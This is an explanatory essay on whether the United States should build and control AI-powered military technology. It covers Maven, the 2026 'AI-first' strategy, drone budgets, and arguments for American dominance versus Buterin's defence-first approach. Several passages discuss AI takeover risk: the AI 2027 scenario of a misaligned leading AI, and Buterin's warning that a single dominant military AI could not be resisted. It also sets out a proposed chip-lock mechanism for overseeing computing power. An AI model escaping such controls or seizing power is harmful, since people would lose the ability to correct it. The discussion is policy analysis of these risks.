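# Should the United States build and control AI-powered military technology? Dominance, defence and the risk of escalation

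## What military AI is and what the United States is building

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from ordering spare parts to selecting and attacking targets. The United States is building a great deal of it, and many supporters argue that the technology is good because America builds and controls it. Are they right, and would the answer change if defending a country were cheaper and easier than attacking one?

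### Kinds of military AI

Much military AI has no direct role in firing weapons. In the late 1980s the United States developed the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, a logistics program that worked out how best to move people and supplies, and in the 1990s the military used it to plan for war against Iraq. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group, recounts this history. Few people are alarmed by such software, though it also strengthens an army by helping it move faster.

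The US military also uses AI closer to the fighting, to recognise targets. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) founded Project Maven in April 2017, at first in partnership with Google. Its neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, sorted through battlefield data and classified possible targets. The data-analysis company Palantir later took over the project, and the resulting Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, meaning AI that finds targets, summarises intelligence or proposes plans for a person who decides. According to GovCIO Media, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven helped to identify and coordinate attacks on 13,000 targets over 38 days during the American strikes on Iran in 2026.

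Once someone has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The idea is older than today's AI. An early version of the Tomahawk cruise missile could have destroyed Soviet ships without direct human control. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means.

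In a drone swarm, many machines share data and coordinate their movements, so one person can direct the whole group. In the Air Force's Loyal Wingman concept, for example, one operator commands several uncrewed aircraft that adapt to threats in flight. A swarm is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, because a person may still approve every strike. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes a request for AI that would automate some of the work behind cyber operations, the attack and defence of computer networks.

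People who argue about these systems usually ask what role a human plays in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding whether to strike, and striking. With a human in the loop, the system proposes attacks and a person must approve each one. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it.

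These labels describe how a system is designed, not how much thought goes into each decision. Maven's 13,000 targets in 38 days average about one every four minutes, day and night. Many officers presumably shared that work, and the total does not show how long any of them spent on a target. Still, a person who has to approve strikes too quickly to consider them has only nominal control, even if the system is classed as having a human in the loop.

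### Some terms from the study of war

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. A weapon can therefore deter a rival only if the rival knows about it.

The offence–defence balance is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of defending against it, for a given pair of opponents and a given aim. Suppose a defender can stop a $3,000 drone only with a $300,000 missile. Even if every missile hits, the attacker may win because the defender runs out of missiles or money. The balance also depends on the attacker's aim, since a drone that can burn down a fuel depot may be useless for occupying a town. In a defence-favouring world, defending is cheaper and easier than attacking in most conflicts.

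In a security dilemma, the steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to arm, even if no state wants a war. A country that builds a missile shield may intend it only for defence, but its neighbour has to consider that a good shield would also let the country strike first with less fear of retaliation.

Escalation is an increase in the violence or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. Examples include a border skirmish that grows into an invasion and a conventional war that turns nuclear.

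"Control" has two meanings in this dispute. Political control concerns who has the authority to decide how military AI is built and used, such as a president, a legislature, a court, a general or a company. Technical control concerns whether the system reliably does what its operators intend. A government can have either without the other. A ruler could use a drone that follows commands perfectly against peaceful opponents, while a drone approved by an elected parliament could mistake a bus for a tank. Trust in American institutions, even if well founded, addresses political control but does not show that the systems are reliable.

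### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" warfighting force. In the six-page memorandum setting out the plan, he calls military AI a race and concludes that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026).

The plan centres on seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each under a single leader. Three concern fighting. Swarm Forge brings elite units together with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, for everything from planning a campaign to executing the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two concern intelligence. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons within hours, and Project Grant is supposed to move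 deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure", a phrase Hegseth does not explain. The remaining two, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, put commercial AI models and agents into the everyday work of the department's three million people.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has already launched Agent Network with the command responsible for the Indo-Pacific, and plans to deploy the first targeting agents within the project's first year. It also gives staff access to models such as Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok through GenAI.mil.

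Hegseth also changed the department's rules for buying and fielding AI. He wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department will also review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

Two of his instructions are central to the argument about control. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what a system does and what people want from it. The memorandum offers no estimate of either risk to support this judgement. He also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days, so that a supplier could not forbid a military application that the law allows. Under such contracts, only the law and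 the chain of command limit how the military uses the AI.

The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which describes a review of ten of them by Congress's auditors. A press release that Soldier Systems (2026) reprinted in the autumn refers to an "SI-First" military, apparently for "super intelligence", so the current slogan may be on the way to being replaced.

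### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced his largest organisational change, an Autonomous Warfare Command, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command. A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services, either in one region or for one kind of task.

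The new Autonomous Warfare Command would also have "service-like authorities". Ordinarily the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and equip forces, and the combatant commands use them. Hegseth wants the new command to buy equipment as well as fight with it, so that soldiers, engineers and companies can change a drone as soon as the enemy learns to beat it. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that he drew this idea from the war in Ukraine, where he believes the ability to adapt has been decisive, rather than any single type of drone.

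A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Owen West, who is on leave from his post as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, runs it with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. The name refers to the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army in expensive armour. France still won the war, as Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, so the battle is a poor precedent for the view that better weapons settle wars.

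In the memo, dated 30 November, West and Strasiser planned to send guidance to the forces by 4 December, confer with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December and nominate a four-star commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. They define part of its mission as "winning the cost exchange", which is the offence–defence balance expressed in money.

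A new combatant command of this kind needs a law. Congress had begun on something similar before Hegseth spoke: in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would permit a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command, and a committee staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that members expected a four-star command to help the military "integrate and go fast". If no law arrives, West and Strasiser wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". So the Pentagon has a way to begin without Congress, though delegation only passes on powers that Hegseth already holds. (Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up a smaller body of its own under the same name in April, as announced in U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).)

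### The money

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Of this, $350 billion is "mandatory" funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress would have to provide this through a special budget procedure called reconciliation rather than its regular yearly spending bills. The biggest sums for AI and drones are all in the mandatory funding. The Department of War overview breaks them down as follows.

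| Request for fiscal year 2027 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Drone Dominance, in total | 53.6 |
| – buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| – defences against uncrewed systems | 14.4 |
| – logistics under attack | 13.5 |
| – software that lets systems work together | 4.5 |
| – personnel, training and institutions | 4.3 |
| AI computing infrastructure | 46.0 |
| "AI-enabled deterrence" (details classified) | 2.4 |
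| Extra money for the Pace-Setting Projects | 0.5 |
| Total | 102.5 |

More than a quarter of the drone money would go to defences against other people's drones, so the programme is not purely a build-up of attack weapons.

Beyond the amounts in the table, the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) includes another $20.6 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, which brings the total for drones and counter-drone technology above $74 billion. It also includes more than $20 billion for cyber capabilities. The Pentagon wants about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that previously received roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. Part of that increase is due to how the figures are presented, because the Pentagon describes the new sum as an investment over several years.

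All of these are requests, so they show only what is intended. On 25 October 2026 Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported that the command's start-up money was to come from a reconciliation bill whose passage was in doubt. Eleven days earlier Hegseth had asked for about $50 billion in reconciliation funds to build autonomous and robotic systems. He spoke of building, within the year, hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems (drones that destroy themselves when they hit), and millions later. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, treats this sum as separate from the $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance. But the official overview also places the $53.6 billion in the reconciliation request, so the two figures may well describe much the same money, and adding them could count it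 twice.

A smaller purchase shows more clearly what the Pentagon is buying. In December 2025 the Army announced that it would spend $1 billion over two years on about 340,000 small drones, or roughly $3,000 each.

### China and Russia

China made AI a national priority in July 2017, with a plan that covered its economy, society and security. In 2020 its leaders officially adopted "intelligentization", the spread of AI through the armed forces, as part of their goal to modernise the People's Liberation Army by 2035. Under a policy of "military-civil fusion", the civilian AI industry works with the military, and Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with state security bodies when asked. In one small example of the result, cited by the Belfer Center study group, researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations,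 the same kind of work as Ender's Foundry.

President Vladimir Putin signalled Russia's ambition in 2017, when he said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Russia has since launched large numbers of one-way attack drones against Ukraine, many of them Russian-built versions of an Iranian design. Most fly to coordinates that someone set before launch, which makes them cheap to build in large numbers but also means they are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here.

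Comparisons of spending are rough, since states count different things as AI and China and Russia publish little. The Belfer group cites an estimate that global military spending on AI was $9.2 billion in 2023 and would reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The Pentagon's request for AI computing infrastructure alone is larger than the 2028 figure. The estimate probably used a much narrower definition of AI, and planned spending has probably also grown faster than it forecast.

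### Three positions

Supporters of American leadership believe the surest way to prevent a war against the United States is a lead so large that no rival expects to win one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, asks whether that view rests on trusting America to stay good, and would rather build technology that makes defending easier than attacking. Advocates of restraint fear the build-up will drive an arms race and make crises harder to contain, and want the United States and its rivals to accept mutual limits.

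## The case for American leadership in military AI

Investors, technology executives and a government commission have all argued that the United States should lead in military AI. They stress different points, but together they rely on five premises:

1. Rivals will build AI weapons whether or not the United States does.
2. Military superiority deters attack.
3. A democracy is a safer holder of that superiority than an autocracy.
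4. The country in the lead can set the rules.
5. A country that holds back alone gives up all of these advantages.

If all five are true, there is a strong case for the United States to build military AI quickly and stay ahead.

Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "a technologically strong America is a force for good in a dangerous world." He reasons that military strength comes from technological strength, and that democracies with weak technology lose to autocracies, which leaves everyone worse off. The manifesto presents these claims as beliefs and offers no evidence for them.

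### Rivals will build anyway

*The Technological Republic* (2025), by Alexander Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs, relies heavily on the first premise. They think America's adversaries will develop battlefield software "whether or not we do", so an engineer in California who refuses to work on weapons changes only which side has the better ones. Their main example is Google, where more than 3,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 against the company's work on Project Maven. Google then declined to renew its contract, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book, *The Technological Republic, in brief*, which repeats that adversaries will not stop for "theatrical debates" about such weapons.

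In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, reported in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* that China was exporting armed drones with autonomous functions. One manufacturer, Ziyan, advertised its Blowfish A3 as able to carry out lethal strikes by itself. Russia had sent ground robots with limited autonomy into combat in Syria, where they performed poorly.

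This is good evidence that rivals would build some AI weapons in any case. It does not show that they would build as many, or as fast, if the United States built fewer. The argument depends on that being roughly true too, because otherwise American restraint would reduce or slow what rivals build.

### Superiority deters

Karp and Zamiska write that the great powers have not fought each other directly for nearly a century (it is about 80 years). They partly credit American military supremacy, though they do not attribute the peace to any single weapon. In a second extract from the book, published by Semafor in 2025, they cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought that the power to hurt is a form of bargaining power. They conclude that a lasting peace often requires "a credible threat of war". They also believe that the age of nuclear deterrence is ending and that AI will take over the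 bomb's role.

In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how large an advantage AI could give. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years.

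He then argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, could do a century of military research in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then be as great an advantage as the coalition's lead over Iraq. The leader might even be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines and missile launchers before they could fire.

The Gulf War shows that a large lead can win a war, but it is weaker evidence that a lead prevents one, since Iraq stayed in Kuwait while the coalition assembled against it. Aschenbrenner also concedes that the incentives to strike first would initially be "tremendous". Each side would want to disable the other's AI data centres before they produced an unbeatable weapon. So even if an established lead deters attack, the years when one country is pulling ahead could be unusually dangerous.

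### Why a democracy should hold the lead

Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or rebel. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with robotic forces and AI surveillance would no longer depend on them and could stay in power permanently. He argues that nobody knows what the right values are, so it is safer to leave power with a democracy, which can notice its mistakes and change course. His argument does not assume that Americans have better values.

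I think this is the best argument for the third premise, but it applies to any leader with perfectly obedient machines, including an elected one.

 

In 2021, NSCAI compared the rules that each country's forces follow. A Pentagon directive requires senior officials to approve lethal autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Military lawyers advise commanders on the use of force. Russia and China had published nothing equivalent. The commission concluded that the Pentagon's procedures were good enough to keep such weapons safe and lawful. But the directive is department policy rather than a statute, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive it. The commission's confidence therefore depended on rules that the Pentagon can relax, although the comparison with China may well still favour the United States.

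### Setting the rules, and the cost of holding back

Aschenbrenner models the fourth premise on nuclear non-proliferation. The United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology, asked them in return not to build bombs, and backed the bargain with its military power. Similarly, he proposes that once it is clear America will win the AI race, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in exchange for accepting safety rules. In a 2024 essay quoted in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a similar mixture of "stick" and "carrot", in which democracies would gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported them.

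The nuclear precedent fits imperfectly because the United States, rather than simply dictating terms as the leader, negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 with the Soviet Union, a rival with its own large arsenal.

A lead could also give the United States time to check that its most powerful systems are safe. Aschenbrenner argues that the country could pause for six months to do this if it were two years ahead, but would feel unable to pause at all if it were only two months ahead.

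NSCAI opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, mainly because nobody could verify compliance. To prove that a weapon was not autonomous, a state would have to let foreign inspectors read its code at short notice, and few states would agree to that. Promises from Russia and China "likely would be empty ones", while law-abiding countries would keep theirs, so a ban would in practice restrain only one side. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, because governments can easily hide or falsify software and training data.

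Aschenbrenner also argues that AI treaties might be less stable than nuclear ones because countries could gain more by cheating. The arms-control agreements of the 1980s left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. If a lead of a few months in AI were decisive, a country that broke a treaty could gain dominance over its rivals.

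NSCAI still wanted the United States, Russia and China to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, even though nobody could verify this either. Presumably it made this exception because a country gains little by secretly automating its nuclear launches but could gain a lot by secretly keeping autonomous drones.

The last premise does not depend on wanting to dominate anyone, because even a country that wanted only to protect itself would need military AI. NSCAI's *Final Report* calls defending without AI against enemies who use it "an invitation to disaster", since people cannot react quickly enough to drone swarms, missiles or automated cyberattacks.

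### Would precise weapons save lives?

Supporters also make a humanitarian argument. According to NSCAI, mistaken identity is the leading cause of accidental attacks in combat, so weapons that recognise targets better should kill fewer civilians. They could also keep detailed records, which would help investigators establish who was responsible for an attack. The commission warned that requiring a person to approve every step might lead commanders to switch to unguided weapons that do more damage. Robert Work, its vice chair, had earlier spoken of a "moral imperative" to explore AI weapons, according to The Next Web's *National security commission led by ex-Google CEO urges US to ignore calls* (2021).

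AI might also save soldiers' lives. An uncrewed vehicle can be destroyed without killing a crew, and Andreessen expects AI to prevent deaths from friendly fire. Karp and Zamiska argue that if a marine asks for a better rifle, the country should build it, and that the same applies to military software, even while citizens argue about whether the war is right.

The best reply is that precision lowers the harm from each attack but may increase the number of attacks. Senior national security experts interviewed for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), warned that AI could make war politically easier and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. A government that expects few of its own soldiers to die may order strikes that it would otherwise avoid. If AI halved the civilian deaths per strike but led a government to carry out three times as many strikes,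 total civilian deaths would rise by half.

Accurate weapons do not necessarily spare enemy soldiers either. In 2022 and 2023, artillery and bombs caused most of the casualties in Ukraine, and fewer than a third were fatal, according to Ferguson. Drones, which can follow a single soldier into a trench, now account for 70–80% of Russian casualties, and more than half of those are fatal. The comparison is rough, and some of the wounded may die because drones make it dangerous to evacuate them.

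The humanitarian argument is therefore strongest for attacks that would happen anyway, and much weaker when AI is the reason a government attacks.

### Who sells to the military

Many supporters of American leadership could profit from it. Palantir sells Maven to the Pentagon, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in 2025 it also won a $30 million government contract for a system that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

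Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired NSCAI. ACS's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban* notes that the other commissioners included Andy Jassy, the founding head of Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle. Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. Andreessen's firm, a16z, invests in companies that it believes support the national interest, and describes this as a business strategy, not a marketing gimmick. Ferguson discloses investments in Microsoft, Nvidia and many AI start-ups.

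These people's investments are a good reason to check their factual claims against evidence from people with less to gain. The investments don't make the argument wrong, and some of these people may have invested because they already believed it.

### Disagreements among supporters

In a February 2026 post, Vinod Khosla, another venture capitalist, wrote that "Putin won't fight fair so we should have autonomous AI weapons for sure" (quoted by Haider, 2026, in *Vinod Khosla Backs Autonomous AI Weapons Amid Anthropic-Pentagon Showdown*). He was disagreeing with Amodei, who had refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for such weapons.

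Amodei supports military use of AI, with two exceptions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic's models already helped the military with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He rejects mass surveillance of Americans because he considers it incompatible with democratic values. He also opposes fully autonomous weapons for now, because he thinks today's AI models are too unreliable to run them and proper oversight does not exist. He thinks such weapons may one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

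Khosla's remark does not answer this objection, because an enemy's ruthlessness is a reason to want autonomous weapons but does not make them work. He could reply that armies have always used imperfect weapons and that an unreliable drone may be better than none. That depends on how often the drone fails and who is nearby when it does.

Amodei also has a deeper worry about the third premise. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he supports arming democracies because he sees no other way to resist autocracies, but only "carefully and within limits". A government that wants to turn its army on its citizens normally needs many people to cooperate, but it would need very few to operate a drone swarm. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. His later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes requiring autonomous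 weapons and the systems that direct them to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers.

Supporters also disagree about the purpose of a lead. Aschenbrenner wants one partly to give the United States room to slow down. Andreessen believes that any slowing of AI costs lives, and counts "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. Hegseth's strategy is closer to Andreessen's view, since it treats delay as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. If the United States never uses its lead to be more cautious, Aschenbrenner's safety argument for having one fails.

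Ferguson, a technology investor and policy analyst, doubts that the United States has much of a lead to protect. He expects AI to favour major powers, but thinks military strength will depend on drone factories, AI systems, battlefield data to train them, and the ability to change old institutions. America is strong in AI and has experience of war, but it is far behind in manufacturing. He notes that a December 2025 Pentagon plan was for 300,000 drones by 2027, while Ukraine expected to make ten million in 2026 and Chinese manufacturers 8 to 15 million (many of the Chinese ones presumably for civilian use). China's main weakness is a lack of battlefield data, because it has not fought a war since 1979.

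Karp and Zamiska complained in 2025 that the Pentagon had requested only $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, or 0.2% of its budget. The request for fiscal year 2027 is so much larger that their complaint is largely out of date. But if Ferguson is right, leadership would also require factories, because computing power will not make up for a lack of them.

### Which premises can be tested

Four of the five premises are mainly factual. Researchers can examine what rivals build, whether rivals build less when the United States builds less, how often strong and weak countries are attacked, and whether past leaders set rules that others obeyed. The claim about one-sided restraint depends partly on whether inspectors could detect cheating, which is both a technical and a political question.

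If rivals will build AI weapons anyway and a country without them cannot defend itself, the United States has good reason to keep up. To justify seeking a lead so large that no rival expects to win a war, supporters also need to show that dominance deters more wars than it provokes, and that America can be trusted with it.

The claim that a democracy is the safer holder of military AI is only partly factual. Historians can compare how democracies and autocracies have used military power, but people also have to decide what counts as safe, and for whom. An American voter and a civilian in a country that America bombs may reasonably disagree. The claim is also a prediction about future American governments, and the conduct of past ones is an uncertain guide to what a government would do with an army that needs very few people.

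## The case for building defence first

The case for American leadership rests partly on a prediction about future American governments, and Vitalik Buterin would rather not rely on one. His November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, a response to Andreessen's manifesto from the previous month, argued that people should ask which technologies they are speeding up, not only how fast.

Buterin thinks technology has made life far better and that delaying it by even ten years would do great harm. He has some sympathy for effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants faster technological progress, but he has doubts about its enthusiasm for AI and weapons.

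### Two bets on America

In 2023 the United States was making weapons that Ukraine immediately used to defend itself, and Buterin found it easy to see how such technology could be a force for good. But one just war does not justify enthusiasm for military technology in general. He argues that such enthusiasm requires believing that the dominant power will be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future.

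Pursuing dominance in AI-powered weapons relies on the United States continuing to behave well and to stay ahead. Its weapons would be in the wrong hands if it behaved badly, and any rival that overtook it would use the methods of war it had pioneered.

In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Buterin warned that an engineer might start working on weapons because of the war in Ukraine and find a year later that the war in the news is in Gaza. He also suggested looking at the question from abroad. Many people might accept their own government becoming all-powerful through AI, but they would probably feel differently if that government were chosen at random from the American, Russian and Chinese governments.

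Weapons programmes outlast the governments that start them, so even a small risk of misuse in each presidential term adds up. Suppose each term has a 95% chance (an invented figure) of passing without a serious misuse of a dominant arsenal. If the terms are independent, the chance of avoiding serious misuse over eight terms, or 32 years, is only 66%.

Supporters of American leadership can reply that they only need to trust America more than they trust China. That is a good reply if somebody has to dominate, but Buterin questions whether anybody has to. In a sequel, *d/acc* (2025), he says he wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". The disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone can build such technology.

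### What d/acc means

Buterin calls his programme d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier relative to attack and don't give more power to a central authority.

The word "differential" comes from an older idea, differential technology development. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. The order matters. For example, a vaccine that exists before an epidemic saves more people than one that arrives a year later. In 2022 a group that included Oxford researchers developed the principle further, proposing to favour technologies that make a dangerous invention safer, protect people from it or replace it.

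Buterin adds the requirement to spread power. The older principle does not clearly rule out a police state, which could also prevent many attacks by watching everyone. Buterin objects that "the center is often itself the source of risk".

Buterin doesn't want to stop progress either. He argues that whoever cheats most on a halt will get ahead unless a totalitarian government enforces it. NSCAI and Aschenbrenner say much the same about arms control, but Buterin concludes that people should build defences faster, not that one country should seek dominance.

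His programme covers physical defence, biology, computer security and information. He counts missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome as defensive, but thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated. He says most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the blast or radiation. He admires Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected. He told 80,000 Hours that he would like equivalents for electricity and food, so that a village could supply itself if the wider system failed.

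Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify, and people disagree about whether weapons can be sorted into offensive and defensive ones.

### Does easy defence make people freer?

If defending were easier, fewer attacks would succeed and fewer people would attempt them. Buterin makes the bolder claim in *d/acc* that people would also be freer. He argues that when attack is easy, people live in constant danger until somebody offers to protect them and then stays in power permanently. They would need such a protector less if defence were easy.

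His main example is Switzerland. Its mountains make it hard to invade, its cantons (provinces) hold much of the power, and its citizens decide major questions by referendum. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, whose peoples, according to the political scientist James C. Scott, lived beyond the reach of the lowland states.

Buterin borrows a contrast between sea powers and land powers from the historian Sarah Paine. An island state such as Britain could trade with foreigners without much fear of invasion, and was more likely to value freedom and openness. On the Eurasian steppe, a grassland with few natural barriers, people had to conquer or be conquered. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he wants technology to give other countries the kind of protection that Switzerland gets from its mountains and Britain from the sea.

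Other places fit Buterin's theory badly. The sea protected Japan too, but its shoguns kept the country closed to most foreigners from the 1630s to the 1850s. Afghanistan's mountains have helped wear down several invaders, but the country has not developed a Swiss-style democracy. Even Switzerland did not let women vote in federal elections until 1971, and Buterin gives Swiss political strategy part of the credit for the country's survival.

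Britain could spend more of its strength on building an empire because the sea protected its home territory. The United States, with an ocean on either side, is in a similar position. A country that is hard to invade may be free at home and still threaten other countries, so Buterin's theory works only if those countries are hard to invade too.

The hardest case for the theory is the Middle Ages, which Buterin raises himself. A small garrison in a castle could hold off a much larger army. But castles belonged to lords, who could use them to dominate the peasants outside as well as to defy the king. Buterin therefore says he wants defence like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". This one-sentence distinction changes the theory a great deal, because it means easy defence supports freedom only if ordinary people control the means of defence.

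In a rival theory, freedom depends more on people's ability to fight than on the ease of defence. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* connects the history of democracy, from Athens and Rome onwards, with who was able to fight. A commenter on *The technology of liberalism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that liberty depends on spreading the power to attack, and that democracy became possible once it was easy to teach a peasant to shoot a knight. If this is right, giving everyone defensive technology would do less for freedom than giving everyone weapons.

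But the steppe fits this theory as poorly as the castle fits Buterin's. Most steppe herdsmen could ride and shoot, so the power to attack was unusually widespread, yet many of them ended up in the armies of Genghis Khan.

The history supports a more modest claim than Buterin's, which is that easy defence helps a free community survive attacks by its neighbours. Whether the community's members are free depends partly on who controls the defences. A missile shield under a president's command is more like a castle than a mountain range in this respect, because someone controls it.

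### Militaries as a source of danger

In *d/acc*, Buterin writes that militaries are the most likely culprits if a superintelligent AI ever causes a catastrophe. He cites the past half-century of biosecurity as evidence that they are willing to do frightening things and can easily make mistakes. He adds that governments by default exempt their own forces, and companies that work closely with them, from safety laws.

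In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems that serve only military purposes. Neither fact shows that militaries are more dangerous than AI companies. The Pentagon gets its most capable models from commercial suppliers, so a military AI disaster could well begin with a flaw in a company's product.

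Buterin returned to the subject in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and humanity's survival depends on whether the leading AI is aligned. Buterin objects that building up one dominant AI would leave nobody able to resist it if it turned out misaligned. He expects political pressure to tie such an AI closely to the military, which would make many alignment methods less likely to work.

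He also criticises Aschenbrenner's plan to win the race and then make China accept limits. He fears it would combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power. If limits are necessary, he would apply them equally to everyone, including the military.

To make exemptions difficult, he suggests building a lock into every industrial AI chip. The chip would run only if it received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Each signature would apply to all chips at once, so nobody could keep a military data centre running while shutting down the rest. In an emergency, the bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. The scheme would need inspections, because a country that makes its own chips could leave out the lock.

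Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. He thinks the best strategy is to ensure that whichever AIs are most powerful at any given time are aligned, and that the world could perhaps tolerate weaker, misaligned ones. He is right that the leading AI's alignment matters most if it could defeat everyone else combined, but if others could stop it, their defences would protect against a mistake in aligning it.

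Buterin has also sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026 he advised the company, "Do not back down", according to DL News' *Vitalik Buterin backs Anthropic in White House clash*.

### What the United States would build and share

Buterin's essays do not include a plan for the American arsenal. Some policies come directly from him, while others are inferences from his principles.

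| Policy | Buterin's own view or an inference? |
|---|---|
| Make power, food and communications harder to disrupt | His own |
| Build interceptors against missiles and drones | He counts them as defensive; making them a priority for the Pentagon is an inference |
| Find and fix software flaws before attackers do | His own |
| Publish designs for vaccines and other civilian defences | His own |
| Share military defences with threatened countries | An inference |
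| Spend less on one-way attack drones | An inference |
| Allow no military exemption from treaties on AI hardware | His own |

One way to apply his principles is to imagine the same system in the hands of an enemy or a worse American government. The United States loses little if China protects its own hospitals and food supply. Interceptors are riskier by this test, since a government with a good enough missile shield might be tempted to strike first, and hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones are riskier still.

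But a defender may need weapons that can attack. Buterin noted in the 80,000 Hours interview that Ukraine had cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet without a navy. He also warned that military technology easily has unintended consequences. So his argument supports changing the balance of American spending, but not scrapping every weapon that can attack.

The Pentagon's plans already fit d/acc better than the name "Drone Dominance" suggests. Logistics under attack and defences against uncrewed systems together make up 52% of the money requested for the programme. That figure is generous because it counts all the logistics money as defensive, and supply lines that survive attack are also useful to an invading army.

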